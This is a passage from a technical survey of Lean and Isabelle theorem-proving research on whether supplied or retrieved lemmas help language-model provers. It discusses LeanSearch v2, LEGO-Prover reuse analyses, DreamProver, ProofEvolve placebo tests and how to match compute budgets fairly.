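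An edit tests for recognition only if nothing else in the prompt reveals the original number. In the divisibility problem, the tester could change the 7 to a 4 throughout the question and supply a correct solution to the new version. If the model's translation still contained the 7, that number would almost certainly have come from the training data.

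## Whether lemmas placed in the prompt help

Experimenters can easily add a lemma to a prompt, although they can rarely remove a proof from a model's weights. Published results on whether supplied lemmas help range from no benefit to five times as many theorems proved. The experiments differ in how they choose the lemmas, which theorems they test and how much the models already know.

### How a lemma reaches the prompt

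*LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the right lemmas can be hard to find. The task is to prove that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) cannot be factored over the integers when p is prime. The textbook proof makes a substitution and applies Eisenstein's criterion. A shorter proof uses three lemmas from distant parts of Mathlib. One rewrites the quotient as a sum of powers of x, another identifies that sum as a cyclotomic polynomial, and the last states that cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible. The problem doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials, so a search for similar wording could easily miss the lemmas about them.

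A retrieval system can build its query from the formal statement, an English description, the goal left over from a failed attempt, or a plan for the proof. In the more elaborate mode of LeanSearch v2, a language model outlines a proof and writes a search query for each step. Another model discards irrelevant results, and a judge model checks whether the remaining lemmas could support the outline. If not, the system revises the outline, up to three times.

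The system then ranks the lemmas in the library. The simplest method matches names, so a theorem mentioning `Nat.Prime` retrieves declarations whose names start with `Nat.Prime`. Another method counts shared words. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail in Rocq, another proof assistant. In its example, the proof must simplify 2ˢ · (m / 2ˢ) to m, and the key lemma, `mulRCA`, says that x(yz) = y(xz). But the symbol for 2ˢ appears twice in the goal, so a word count favours lemmas about exponentials. The paper's system instead has a model write a plan. One step is to rearrange the multiplication, which is close in meaning to an English description of `mulRCA`.

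On 200 theorems, switching the search from word counts to plans raised the number proved from 118 to 128. When the model also checked its own tactics, the same switch raised the number from 130 to 138. Sun and colleagues did not test the model without retrieved material, so these figures show that one search is better than the other but don't show whether lemmas help.

Searches by meaning usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. For LeanSearch v2, a language model described every Mathlib declaration in English, starting with the most basic ones so that later descriptions could build on earlier ones. The system finds the 50 descriptions closest to the query. A second model, the reranker, then takes the query together with each of these descriptions and estimates how likely the description is to be relevant.

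Finally, the system inserts the top results into the prompt. A typical entry contains a name and a formal statement, such as this one for Fermat's little theorem:

```
theorem ZMod.pow_card_sub_one_eq_one {p : ℕ} [Fact (Nat.Prime p)]
    {a : ZMod p} (ha : a ≠ 0) : a ^ (p - 1) = 1
```

A file that starts with `import Mathlib` can already use this theorem, so the entry only shows the prover that the theorem exists and what it is called. Some systems also include proofs. Sun and colleagues insert eight lemmas and eight complete proofs, so the model can imitate the proofs as well as cite the lemmas. They consider only results already available where the target theorem appears in the project, because a later result might depend on that theorem.

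Developers often measure a search by its recall, the share of the lemmas in a reference proof that appear among the first K results:

```
recall@K = |top K results ∩ lemmas in the reference proof|
           / |lemmas in the reference proof|
```

When scoring retrieval, Gao and colleagues accept interchangeable lemmas and, for some theorems, alternative proofs, so that one proof isn't treated as the only right answer. On 69 research-level theorems, the first ten results of LeanSearch v2 contained on average 46.1% of the lemmas needed. They contained all the lemmas needed for a complete proof for only 30.4% of the theorems.

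### Four prompts and five models

In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on all 488 miniF2F problems. The first had no added context. The second contained entries from a graph of 364 basic theorems and definitions from Mathlib, joined by 9,434 links such as "generalizes" and "analogous-to", most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had inferred. The model being tested chose five relevant entries, and a program added all their neighbours. The third prompt contained Mathlib lemmas found by name, and the fourth combined the graph entries with the Mathlib lemmas.

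The Stanford University study tested five models. Two were different sizes of the general-purpose model Qwen3, and two were the Goedel-Prover-V2 models, which developers made by training those Qwen3 models further on Lean proofs. This allows a comparison between the effects of Lean training and added context. The fifth model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had 32 attempts per problem, and after the first attempt it used Lean's error messages to revise its previous one. The table gives the number of problems solved.

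| Model | No context | Graph | Mathlib lemmas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 48 | 62 | 46 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 205 | 219 | 204 | 205 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 237 | 234 | 235 | 208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 365 | 358 | 359 | 366 |

Lean training raised the share of problems solved by 33 to 38 percentage points with every prompt. The largest gain from added context was 14 problems, or 2.9 points. Adding Mathlib lemmas found by name did not help any model solve more problems, and the small losses could easily be due to chance.

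The evidence is thin for Nabi and colleagues' conclusion that context from the graph helps small models and hurts large ones. Only two of the five changes are significant at the 0.05 level, the gain of 14 for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B (p = 0.029) and the loss of 14 for Qwen3-32B (p = 0.007). If the graph made no difference to any model, five independent tests would still have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The gain could therefore be due to chance, though the loss is harder to explain that way.

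Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had the worst result in the table, solving 29 fewer problems with both kinds of context than with none. This was largely because the prompt was too long for the model to process on 28 problems, which the researchers counted as failures. Excluding those 28 problems, the difference shrinks to six.

Several features of the design may have made the lemmas less useful. The added context appeared only in the first prompt, so a model that built its proof around a retrieved lemma no longer had the lemma's statement when it tried to fix errors. This might explain why Sonnet solved more problems with Mathlib lemmas at the first attempt (210, against 198 without) but fewer after three attempts (290, against 299). The prompt also presented the list of lemmas under the heading "informal proof sketch", which could have confused the models. Each model also selected its own context,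 so a weak model may have received worse lemmas as well as being worse at using them.

### Four conditions are also four fresh starts

The models solved somewhat different problems with each prompt, which the totals don't show. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 205 problems without context, but 241 with at least one of the four prompts. The four prompts together had 128 attempts per problem, compared with 32 without context, so an appendix repeats the comparison with eight attempts per prompt, for a total of 32.

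| Model | No context, 32 attempts | Any of four prompts, 8 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 79 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 205 | 232 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 237 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 365 | 370 |

Fresh starts could explain this result even if different context does not help with different problems. The 32 attempts without context form a single chain of revisions, while the four prompts give the model four fresh starts. Suppose a fresh start leads to a proof within eight attempts 30% of the time, and a further 24 revisions raise this only to 40% because the model is stuck on a bad approach. Four fresh starts of eight attempts would then succeed 76% of the time without any added lemmas.

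Chains of revisions solve fewer new problems as they continue. Without context, Sonnet solved 349 problems within ten attempts and only 16 more in the next 22. Running the prompt without context four times, with eight attempts each, would test whether starting again helps by itself. The appendices do not report this test, and the 28 released runs correspond to one run for each combination of model, prompt and test. Varying the prompt may still have helped, because the researchers sampled with little randomness and fresh starts from an unchanged prompt might resemble one another. But the study does not separate that benefit from the benefit of starting again.

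Nabi and colleagues also count problems across miniF2F, PutnamBench and MathOlympiadBench. Sonnet solved 45 problems with at least one kind of added context but not without, and 13 only without. They describe this as a ratio of roughly three to one in favour of added context. But three runs had added context and only one did not. If all four runs had used the same prompt, and each had a chance p of solving a given problem, then

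```
solved only by one or more of the other three:  (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)³)
solved only by the first run:                   p × (1 − p)³
ratio:                                          (3 − 3p + p²) / (1 − p)²
```

The ratio is never below 3 and increases with p, so the observed ratio of about 3.5 is what one might expect if the added context had no effect.

### Searching by meaning for harder theorems

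Other experiments from 2026 found much larger benefits. Gao and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt each problem in FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, and revise its answer up to eight times. The model solved four problems without retrieval, 14 with the simpler mode of LeanSearch v2, which searches only after a failed attempt, and 20 with the more elaborate mode.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, extend this search by following the links between results in Mathlib. Their system starts from the lemmas whose descriptions best match the query and then moves repeatedly to results that those lemmas use. At each step it has a 15% chance of jumping back to one of the starting lemmas:

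```
new scores = 0.15 × starting scores + 0.85 × scores passed along the links
```

Results that Lean Graph Search frequently visits become candidates, even if their descriptions look nothing like the query. For a query describing a natural transformation, a concept from category theory, LeanSearch v2 found a function for constructing natural transformations, but its first 100 results did not include the definition. Lean Graph Search followed a link from that function to the definition and ranked it third.

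In the proving experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro had up to 32 attempts. After each failure, it could write five search queries and see up to 50 results for each. These are the numbers of problems solved with the simpler mode of each system:

| Test | Problems | No search | LeanSearch v2 | Lean Graph Search | Cost of Lean Graph Search relative to no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-H | 100 | 47 | 70 | 71 | 1.09 |
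| Theorems from Mathlib contributions | 50 | 23 | 39 | 41 | 0.78 |
| Olympiad problems, basic | 30 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 1.40 |
| Olympiad problems, advanced | 30 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1.88 |

Each system ran once, so the small differences between the two searches may mean little. The difference between searching and not searching is much harder to dismiss on the first two tests. Extra attempts did not make up for the lack of search. On FATE-H, Gemini solved more problems in eight attempts with Lean Graph Search (53) than in 32 attempts without it. On the theorems from Mathlib, searching also lowered the total cost.

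The retrieved lemmas may not account for all of the improvement. To write a query, a model has to work out what the proof needs, which could help even if the search returned nothing. Replacing the search results with irrelevant lemmas would show how much writing the query helps by itself. The theorems from Mathlib also come from contributions that the library has accepted, so a search of a later version could return the target theorem itself.

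Name matching is cruder than searching by meaning, which may explain part of the contrast with the Stanford results. The type of problem probably matters too, since even Lean Graph Search helped less with olympiad problems than with graduate algebra. Competition problems tend to rely on a few familiar lemmas that a prover may already know.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *DAPS*. They trained a search system to find lemmas that belong together in a proof. The lemmas it found raised Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's score on the test half of miniF2F from 49.9% to 54.0%, with four attempts per problem. That is about ten more problems out of 244, a slightly larger gain than any in the Stanford table. The same model started lower in the Stanford study, solving only 42.0% of miniF2F without context despite having 32 attempts. The two starting scores cover different sets of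 problems, but the Stanford researchers had also turned off the model's written reasoning and used one generic prompt for every model, so their score may understate its ability.

### Lemmas taken from the reference proof

Some experiments skip the search and supply the lemmas that a known proof uses. This gives away part of the solution, because the model no longer has to pick out the few results that lead to a proof from the hundreds of thousands in Mathlib and the project itself.

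Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremBench*, go further and turn the lemmas into hypotheses. Applied to the theorem that a·c + b is even when a and b are, their method would give something like this:

```
theorem mul_add_even (a b c : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b)
    (h₁ : ∀ m k : ℕ, Even m → Even (m * k))
    (h₂ : ∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n)) :
    Even (a * c + b) :=
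  h₂ _ _ (h₁ a c ha) hb
```

The prover may assume `h₁` and `h₂`, so it only has to combine them. In the plain version of the task, it would also have to come up with these facts and either find them in Mathlib or prove them.

TheoremBench contains nearly a hundred classical theorems from Lean projects. These are the success rates with 64 attempts, on the theorems that appear in both versions:

| Model | Plain statement | Lemmas as hypotheses |
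|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 57 theorems. If the set was that size, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 went from proving 3 to 15 and Kimina from 3 to 4. Pham and colleagues conclude that premises help only models that can use them. This is plausible, though Kimina's gain of one theorem is weak evidence about its ability. The comparison also doesn't separate two benefits, since the prover learns which lemmas matter and no longer has to prove them. A prompt that listed the same lemmas without proving them would separate the two.

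*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects about software, using two prompts. The "curated" prompt included the definitions and lemmas from other files that the reference proof used, along with any definitions needed to understand them. The other prompt included the curated material and as much of the rest of the project as would fit. Both omitted the proofs of the lemmas. The general-purpose models wrote eight proofs per theorem and could revise each one up to three times, while Goedel-Prover-V2 could not revise its proofs.

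| Model | Curated context | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Both prompts contained the relevant lemmas, so the differences in score show the effect of everything else in the project. The extra material lowered Gemini's score by 6.2 points. Some of it may have helped, in which case the rest lowered the score by more than that. For example, a model proving `soundness_to_u32` could use the neighbouring theorem `soundness_to_u64` as a guide, but the curated prompt left that theorem out because the reference proof does not use it. Even with the relevant lemmas selected for it, the best model failed on 59% of the theorems, so finding lemmas was far from the only difficulty.

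Gemini proved 41% of a subset of 100 theorems when the prompt contained the whole project but not the earlier lemmas from the theorem's own file. It proved 65% when Xin and colleagues added the statements of those lemmas. Neither prompt in the main experiment shows how much lemmas help compared with having none, though this smaller comparison comes closer.

### When supplied lemmas help and when they distract

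A lemma in the prompt can add information only if the prover would not have produced it on its own. This is most likely for definitions and lemmas that belong to one project, or that are too new to have been in the training data. The theorems in VeriSoftBench depend directly on an average of 11.6 items from other files in their project, whereas PutnamBench problems depend on none. GPT-4o did better on the miniCTX theorems when its prompt included the preceding part of the file, which fits this pattern.

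Rarely used lemmas are also likely to help when placed in the prompt, but search systems tend to miss them. Chen and colleagues found that the most-used tenth of Mathlib's declarations receive 56% of all references. A search system trained on such data tends to return popular lemmas, which the prover has probably already learned.

The prover must also be good enough at Lean to use the lemmas it is given. Qwen3-8B solved only 33 miniF2F problems unaided, and the added context helped it solve at most three more, although it presumably had the most room to improve. Supplied lemmas may therefore help most when a model writes Lean well but cannot recall the relevant part of the library. Gemini 3.1 Pro on graduate algebra could be an example, although nobody measured which lemmas it could already recall.

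Irrelevant material seems to do more harm as the prompt gets longer. In the two VeriSoftBench projects that exceed 200,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro proved 17.6% of the theorems with curated context and 10.9% with as much of the project as would fit. The corresponding figures for the smaller projects were 47.6% and 43.7%. The Stanford prompts could also be very long, because they included every neighbour of the five chosen entries, and entries had more than 31 neighbours on average. This may be why context from the graph made Qwen3-32B perform worse. Even a relevant lemma can mislead the model, for example by suggesting a general method for a problem that `omega` would solve in one step.

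### A mathematical skill or an inflated score

Mathematicians routinely cite known theorems, and their proofs aren't valued less for it. Mathlib's contributors discourage reproving what the library already contains. In the cyclotomic example, the hard part is recognising that an ordinary-looking quotient belongs to a known family of polynomials. A prover that recognises this has shown mathematical skill, even if the rest of the proof takes one line. A test that hid the library would also be a poor measure of how useful the prover is in practice, since anyone who works in Lean can search Mathlib.

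A good search can turn a test of proving into a test of looking things up. Xu and colleagues instruct their planning model to look first for general theorems that might imply the conclusion directly. This is sensible when using Mathlib, but if the target is a simple corollary of a library theorem, a success shows only that the system found that theorem. Anyone who used the score to predict how well the model would handle unformalised mathematics would then expect too much.

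Who chose the lemmas matters a great deal. A prover's users can usually search the same library as the prover. But if the experimenter took the lemmas from the reference proof, the score shows roughly what the prover could do with a perfect search, which no user has. The earlier lemmas in a theorem's own file are an intermediate case. A user working on that project would have them too, but people often write such lemmas as steps towards the theorem that follows, so some of Gemini's improvement from 41% to 65% may be because someone had already broken the proof into steps.

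## Whether the proof uses the lemmas it was given

A prover may score higher with a library of lemmas for reasons largely unrelated to what the lemmas state. A longer prompt can change how a model writes, and a system that builds its own library uses extra computation to do so. Researchers test whether the lemmas matter by looking for them in the finished proofs, or by replacing them with irrelevant ones and seeing whether the score falls. Such checks found almost no sign that the library helped LEGO-Prover, the best-known early system with a growing library. Two systems from 2026 have done better on these checks.

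### Measures of use and reuse

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) measure lemma use in several ways, most of which only require searching the proof for the lemma's text.

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Verbatim use | The proof contains the whole lemma, word for word. |
| Use by name | The proof contains the lemma's name. |
| Loose use | The proof contains much of the lemma's text in the same order. |
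| Reuse | At least two proofs of different theorems use the lemma, by any of these measures. |

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) gives an example of verbatim use. The task was to show that (xy − 1)² + (x + y)² is at least 1, and the model copied the lemma `step3`, x² + y² + x²y² + 1 ≥ 1, from its prompt. The paper's example of use by name is less convincing. The lemma `algebra_1_generalized` in the prompt is about (a + b)² for natural numbers, but the lemma with that name in the model's proof expands (a − b)(a + c) for real numbers. A search for names therefore counts some lemmas that the model replaced with different ones.

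The measure of loose use is meant to catch lemmas that a model copies with small changes. It is a form of edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Insertions are free, because a lemma is usually only part of a proof. The published scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for closer copies:

```
loose use = 1 − (pieces of the lemma deleted or replaced)
                / (pieces in the lemma)
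```

The pieces are whatever stands between spaces. Suppose the prompt contains the first of these lemmas and the proof contains the second:

```
lemma double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := by use n
lemma twice_even (m : ℕ) : Even (m + m) := by use m
```

The first lemma has 14 pieces. Five need replacing (the lemma's name and the four pieces that contain the variable `n`), so the score is 1 − 5/14, or 0.64. This is low for what is really the same lemma. If the prompt also contained `lemma zero_even : Even 0 := by simp`, five of that lemma's eight pieces (`lemma`, `:`, `Even`, `:=` and `by`) would appear in the proof in the right order. It would score 0.63 although it contributed nothing to the proof.

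Longer lemmas give clearer results. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues report the scores for a problem about the product (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)…(2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴), which equals 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸. A lemma that the model copied almost exactly scored 0.96. Two versions of the lemma k¹² = (k⁶)² scored about 0.70, and a lemma about an unrelated function scored 0.38. The copied lemma gives a formula for the product of the first n factors, so the problem is the case n = 7, and it would be hard to find another problem that needs this lemma.

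### What a proof's dependencies show

Lean's kernel checks an explicit proof that names every theorem it relies on, so a program can follow these names to list all the proof's dependencies. For the theorem about even numbers, the short proof `ha.add hb` depends on `Even.add`, while the four-tactic proof does not cite it. The list is more reliable than a search of the text because it includes lemmas that an automatic tactic such as `simp` used without naming them, and leaves out lemmas that the model wrote down but never applied.

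Dependencies also make it easy to measure reuse across a whole library. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a Lean library for a young area of theory that studies how a program can produce new valid strings after seeing examples of a language. The library covers 30 papers and records each declaration's direct dependencies. Of its 252 core declarations, 134 are each used directly by at least two papers, and 60 by at least five.

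But a list of dependencies omits a lemma if the model only imitated its proof. Suppose the prompt contains a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the model adapts it to two even numbers. The new proof doesn't cite the old one, so the list leaves it out, even if the model would have failed without it.

*ProofEvolve* describes a system with one library of each kind. The first, ProofLib, has 158 lemmas installed in Lean, so any that a proof cites appear among its dependencies. Open-weight models solved 11 problems from two benchmarks with this system, and *ProofEvolve* traces a ProofLib lemma in only one of the 11 proofs. The second library is a store of 5,546 proved theorems that the system can only show to the model as worked examples. Lean never loads this store, so no proof can depend on it. The store still raised the prover's score, a benefit that checking dependencies alone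 would miss.

Dependencies can also overstate how much a model used the lemmas it was given. A proof that cites `Even.add` depends on that lemma, but the model may have learned it in training and not used the copy in its prompt.

### LEGO-Prover's growing library

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) introduced a system for Isabelle, another proof assistant, that stores the lemmas it proves in a library and retrieves them for later problems. Its prover starts from an English proof, lists lemmas that might help, retrieves similar ones from the library and writes a formal proof. Meanwhile, its evolver tries to prove the lemmas the prover listed and makes old ones more general, for example by replacing particular numbers with variables.

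The system solved 45.5% of the miniF2F test problems when given English proofs written by a language model, and 50% when given human ones. Draft, Sketch, and Prove, the comparison system, turns an English proof into a formal one without a library and had solved 38.5%. *LEGO-Prover* credits the improvement to the growing library.

In 2024, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked this using logs that the system's developers released. The logs cover the final, successful attempt at each solved problem, in four runs that together solved 495. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for these attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When they matched lemmas by name instead, six appeared in two solutions each.

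The logs do not rule out all reuse, since the evolver could have built new lemmas from old ones, or the model could have learned from a lemma without copying it. The researchers therefore gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original. The test used only 12 problems and two trials, though, and a library built from 12 problems contains little that other problems could use. Still, if lemmas from other problems had caused most of the improvement, one might expect a larger loss.

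The 2024 paper includes a larger test on TroVE, a system that writes Python functions to solve mathematical word problems and stores some of them for later use. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each problem, and five of them import a stored function. In 3,201 test questions, correct solutions reused a stored function three times (once to check for perfect squares and twice to check for primes). Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then replaced the five importing attempts with five that did not use stored functions, keeping the total at 15 so that the comparison was fair. The new version did better in three of the four subjects, and significantly better in two of them.

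### The same system at the same cost

In 2025, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran LEGO-Prover again with three newer models and found that the models did use lemmas from their prompts. GPT-4o-mini produced 189 successful proofs over three runs of the full miniF2F test. Of these, 13 contained a retrieved lemma word for word and 47 contained the name of one. But none of the 583 lemmas in the prompts appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems, and only one appeared by name in two. That one doesn't really count, because the name occurred in a faulty step that an automatic repair program then replaced.

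To look for looser copying, the researchers compared retrieved lemmas with lemmas the same model had written for the same set of problems but the system had not retrieved. The retrieved lemmas were more likely to have very high loose-use scores in at least one proof, but they were no more likely to have high scores in proofs of two different problems. The researchers conclude that the model uses its lemmas, but that each is too specific to help with more than one problem.

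The evidence against reuse is stronger than the evidence for use. LEGO-Prover retrieves lemmas because they resemble the current problem, so they would probably resemble its proof even if the model had never read them. The same model also wrote the lemmas, often for that problem, and might write them again. Comparing the lemmas with a proof written without them would settle whether the model used them. The researchers found no difference when they looked for reuse, even though this resemblance could only have made the retrieved lemmas look more useful than they were.

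If the lemmas were not helping with new problems, something else must explain LEGO-Prover's higher scores, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest extra computation. The original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts but did not count the work of the evolver, which runs alongside the prover. From the price of the model calls, they estimate that a LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much as a Draft, Sketch, and Prove attempt with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The last column below shows the results when LEGO-Prover gets fewer attempts, so that both systems cost the same.

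| Model | Share of the miniF2F test | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover is slightly ahead when both systems get the same number of attempts. On a tenth of the test, which is 24 problems, its lead with GPT-4o is a single problem. At equal cost, LEGO-Prover is never clearly ahead, and with GPT-4o-mini it is far behind.

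LEGO-Prover might need many attempts before its library becomes useful, and cutting its attempts would hide that. The researchers therefore also tried giving Draft, Sketch, and Prove more attempts instead, until it had cost about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. Draft, Sketch, and Prove matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout, though the researchers could not afford the full comparison with o3-mini.

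The re-examination's best model on the full test solved 25.8% with human English proofs, while the original system had solved 50% with an older model, and nobody has explained the difference. Rewording the prompts did not help. The released code also loaded every test problem into the evolver's database at the start, and the extra problems may have made it less effective in the runs on smaller subsets. The 2025 runs may therefore not show LEGO-Prover at its best, but the 2024 study also found hardly any reuse in the logs of the original, high-scoring runs.

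### DreamProver's smaller library

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, set out to learn lemmas that do carry over. Their system alternates between two stages. In the first, it tries to prove about 100 training theorems from one area of mathematics, breaking the hard ones into smaller claims. In the second, it groups similar claims, uses a language model to propose more general lemmas helpful for each group, and proves them. When the library is full, it drops the lemmas it has used least. After five cycles the library holds fewer than 100 lemmas, so they all fit in the prompt and the system doesn't need to search.

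These are the results on new theorems, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the model:

| Area | Lemmas learned | Lemmas used on new theorems | Total uses | Theorems proved | Proved with a learned lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues report that DreamProver reused 58% of its lemmas, and that the lemmas contributed to 71% of the proved theorems. The 58% is the average of the percentages for the three areas. Pooling all the lemmas gives 54%.

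A lemma counts as "reused" here if it helps prove just one new theorem, which is a weaker standard than in the LEGO-Prover studies. In number theory, 29 lemmas had 37 uses in total, so at most eight helped more than once. Only the inequality library has clearly versatile lemmas, averaging 2.7 uses per lemma used. A single use is still better evidence than it was for LEGO-Prover, because DreamProver learned its lemmas from separate training theorems.

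A citation doesn't show that the model needed the lemma. The number theory library includes Fermat's little theorem, the infinitude of primes and Dirichlet's theorem, which are all in Mathlib, so the model could often have cited Mathlib's version instead.

The best evidence that the library helps is that DreamProver solved 104 of the 154 inequalities with it and 55 without it. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower-quality libraries. The system solved 61 when it learned its lemmas in one pass and retrieved them by meaning, much as LEGO-Prover does. It solved 53 when it did not group similar claims first, which left the library large and cluttered. In that last run, filling the prompt with less useful lemmas brought no improvement, but this is only a rough placebo test because the library was also much bigger.

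### Whether DreamProver's comparisons matched budgets

Zhang and colleagues compare DreamProver with Hilbert, a system that also breaks theorems into smaller claims but has no lasting library. DreamProver proved more theorems in every area and used on average 48% fewer output tokens per theorem. This figure leaves out the tokens used to learn the library, which they report separately. If their training figure is an average over 100 training theorems, including it makes DreamProver's total about the same as Hilbert's for inequalities and number theory, and about 40% higher for combinatorics. The count also leaves out input tokens, although DreamProver has to read its library repeatedly.

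So most of the saving disappears when learning is included, but DreamProver still proves more theorems. At roughly equal total output, it proved 104 inequalities to Hilbert's 89, and 37 number theory problems to Hilbert's 16. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the library, however, because Hilbert differs in other ways, such as combining GPT-5.3-Codex with a specialised prover.

Removing the library is a cleaner test, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens the version without a library used. Learning the inequality library took a bit more than a third as many output tokens as the tests. A fair comparison would let the version without a library use those tokens for further attempts. It would have to nearly double its score to match the version with the library, which seems unlikely with that many extra tokens.

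### Random lemmas as a placebo

A placebo lemma is an irrelevant lemma of similar length and form to the one under test. Like a placebo in a medical trial, it shows how much of an improvement comes from adding any lemma to the prompt at all. For `Even.add`, one could use `lt_min`, the lemma that a number smaller than two others is smaller than their minimum. It has two hypotheses and a short conclusion, as `Even.add` does, but it doesn't help with even numbers.

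Drawing lemmas at random from the same library is a convenient way to get many placebos. They have the same style as the relevant lemmas, and the prompt contains the same number of them. A gain from random lemmas would mean that the model benefits from seeing examples of Lean in general, and any further gain from relevant lemmas would come from choosing them well. The lemmas that LEGO-Prover had not retrieved don't serve this purpose, because the researchers used them only as a baseline for textual similarity and never put them in a prompt.

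*ProofEvolve* reports an experiment with random lemmas. Its developers had the model Qwen3.5-397B attempt 9,968 theorems from Lean Workbook once each, and stored the 5,546 proofs that Lean accepted. They then tested the same model on 744 other Lean Workbook theorems, with one attempt at each. The table gives the average of three runs.

| Stored theorems and proofs in the prompt | Theorems proved | Gain, in points |
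|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | |
| Eight chosen at random | 49.6% | 0.1 |
| Eight most similar to the target | 53.4% | 3.9 |
| 64 most similar to the target | 54.8% | 5.3 |

The scores typically varied by less than a point between runs, so the gain of about four points is unlikely to be chance. Random examples gave essentially no benefit, which rules out a longer prompt or extra practice with Lean as the explanation. Any difference in length between the random and relevant examples would hardly explain the gap. More examples or a larger store didn't help consistently, and with only 1,000 stored proofs, eight similar examples already added 3.3 points.

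The model had written all the stored proofs itself, so they contained nothing it could not produce, at least for the right theorem. The benefit must therefore come from supplying a technique at the right moment.

One of the new theorems shows how this might work. It states that |x(x − 1)(x⁶ + 2x⁴ + 3x² + 4)| is less than 5/2 when x is between 0 and 1. One retrieved example proves that x − x² lies between 0 and 1/4 on the same interval, and gives Lean the hint that (x − 1/2)² is never negative. The model's proof of the new theorem uses the same hint several times but never cites the example. The model proved the theorem in two of three runs with relevant examples and in none without examples. But it also succeeded once with random examples, so a single case like this is weak evidence that the relevant examples made the difference.

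### What the stored proofs cost

Every condition in this experiment had one attempt per theorem, the same output limit and no chance to correct errors, so the comparison is a fair test of what the examples contribute to an attempt. But it doesn't count the computing time needed to build the store, which was about five hours on 128 graphics processors. Three runs of one condition take about seven hours, so the developers could have used that time to make roughly two more attempts at every test theorem instead.

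Those attempts would probably have helped more. Over the three runs, the model proved theorems with relevant examples 351 times when the matching run without examples had failed. The net gain was only about 87, so it must have succeeded only without examples about 264 times, or 88 times per run. Adding one attempt without examples would therefore have raised the score by about 12 points, three times as much as the store did. The store becomes more worthwhile if people use it for many more theorems, since they build it only once. Nobody has tested whether it would still help when each theorem gets many attempts.

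*ProofEvolve* also notes that in 322 of the 351 cases, the new proof was not a word-for-word copy of any proof in the prompt. This is some evidence against simple copying, but the comparison ignored only comments and spacing, so a copy with one renamed variable would count as new. Many of the 351 successes were also probably not due to the examples, given how often the reverse happened.

A separate experiment used artificial families of theorems, in which each theorem was built from lemmas that earlier ones had established. The full system proved 19.8% of the theorems when it kept its library between theorems, and 7.3% when it started each theorem with an empty library. This shows that the system can reuse its results when the theorems are designed for reuse, which real theorems seldom are.

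### Finding near-copies of test theorems

If the store contains a test theorem under another name, a higher score only shows that the model can copy. Lean Workbook contains many repeated problems, so ProofEvolve removed duplicates before dividing it into stored and test theorems. Theorems counted as duplicates if they differed only in the names of their variables, or if their statements or English descriptions shared most of their wording. This reduced 20,554 theorems to 10,968. The largest group of similar theorems had 106 members.

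The developers then checked for copies that these comparisons had missed. For each of 1,000 test theorems, they gathered the 64 most similar entries in the store and asked five Claude models whether any entry was the same problem with different names or numbers, or had a proof that would work if copied. They removed a test theorem if at least two models flagged it.

| Models that flagged the theorem | Number of test theorems | Decision |
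|---|---|---|
| None | 624 | Kept |
| One | 120 | Kept |
| Two | 57 | Removed |
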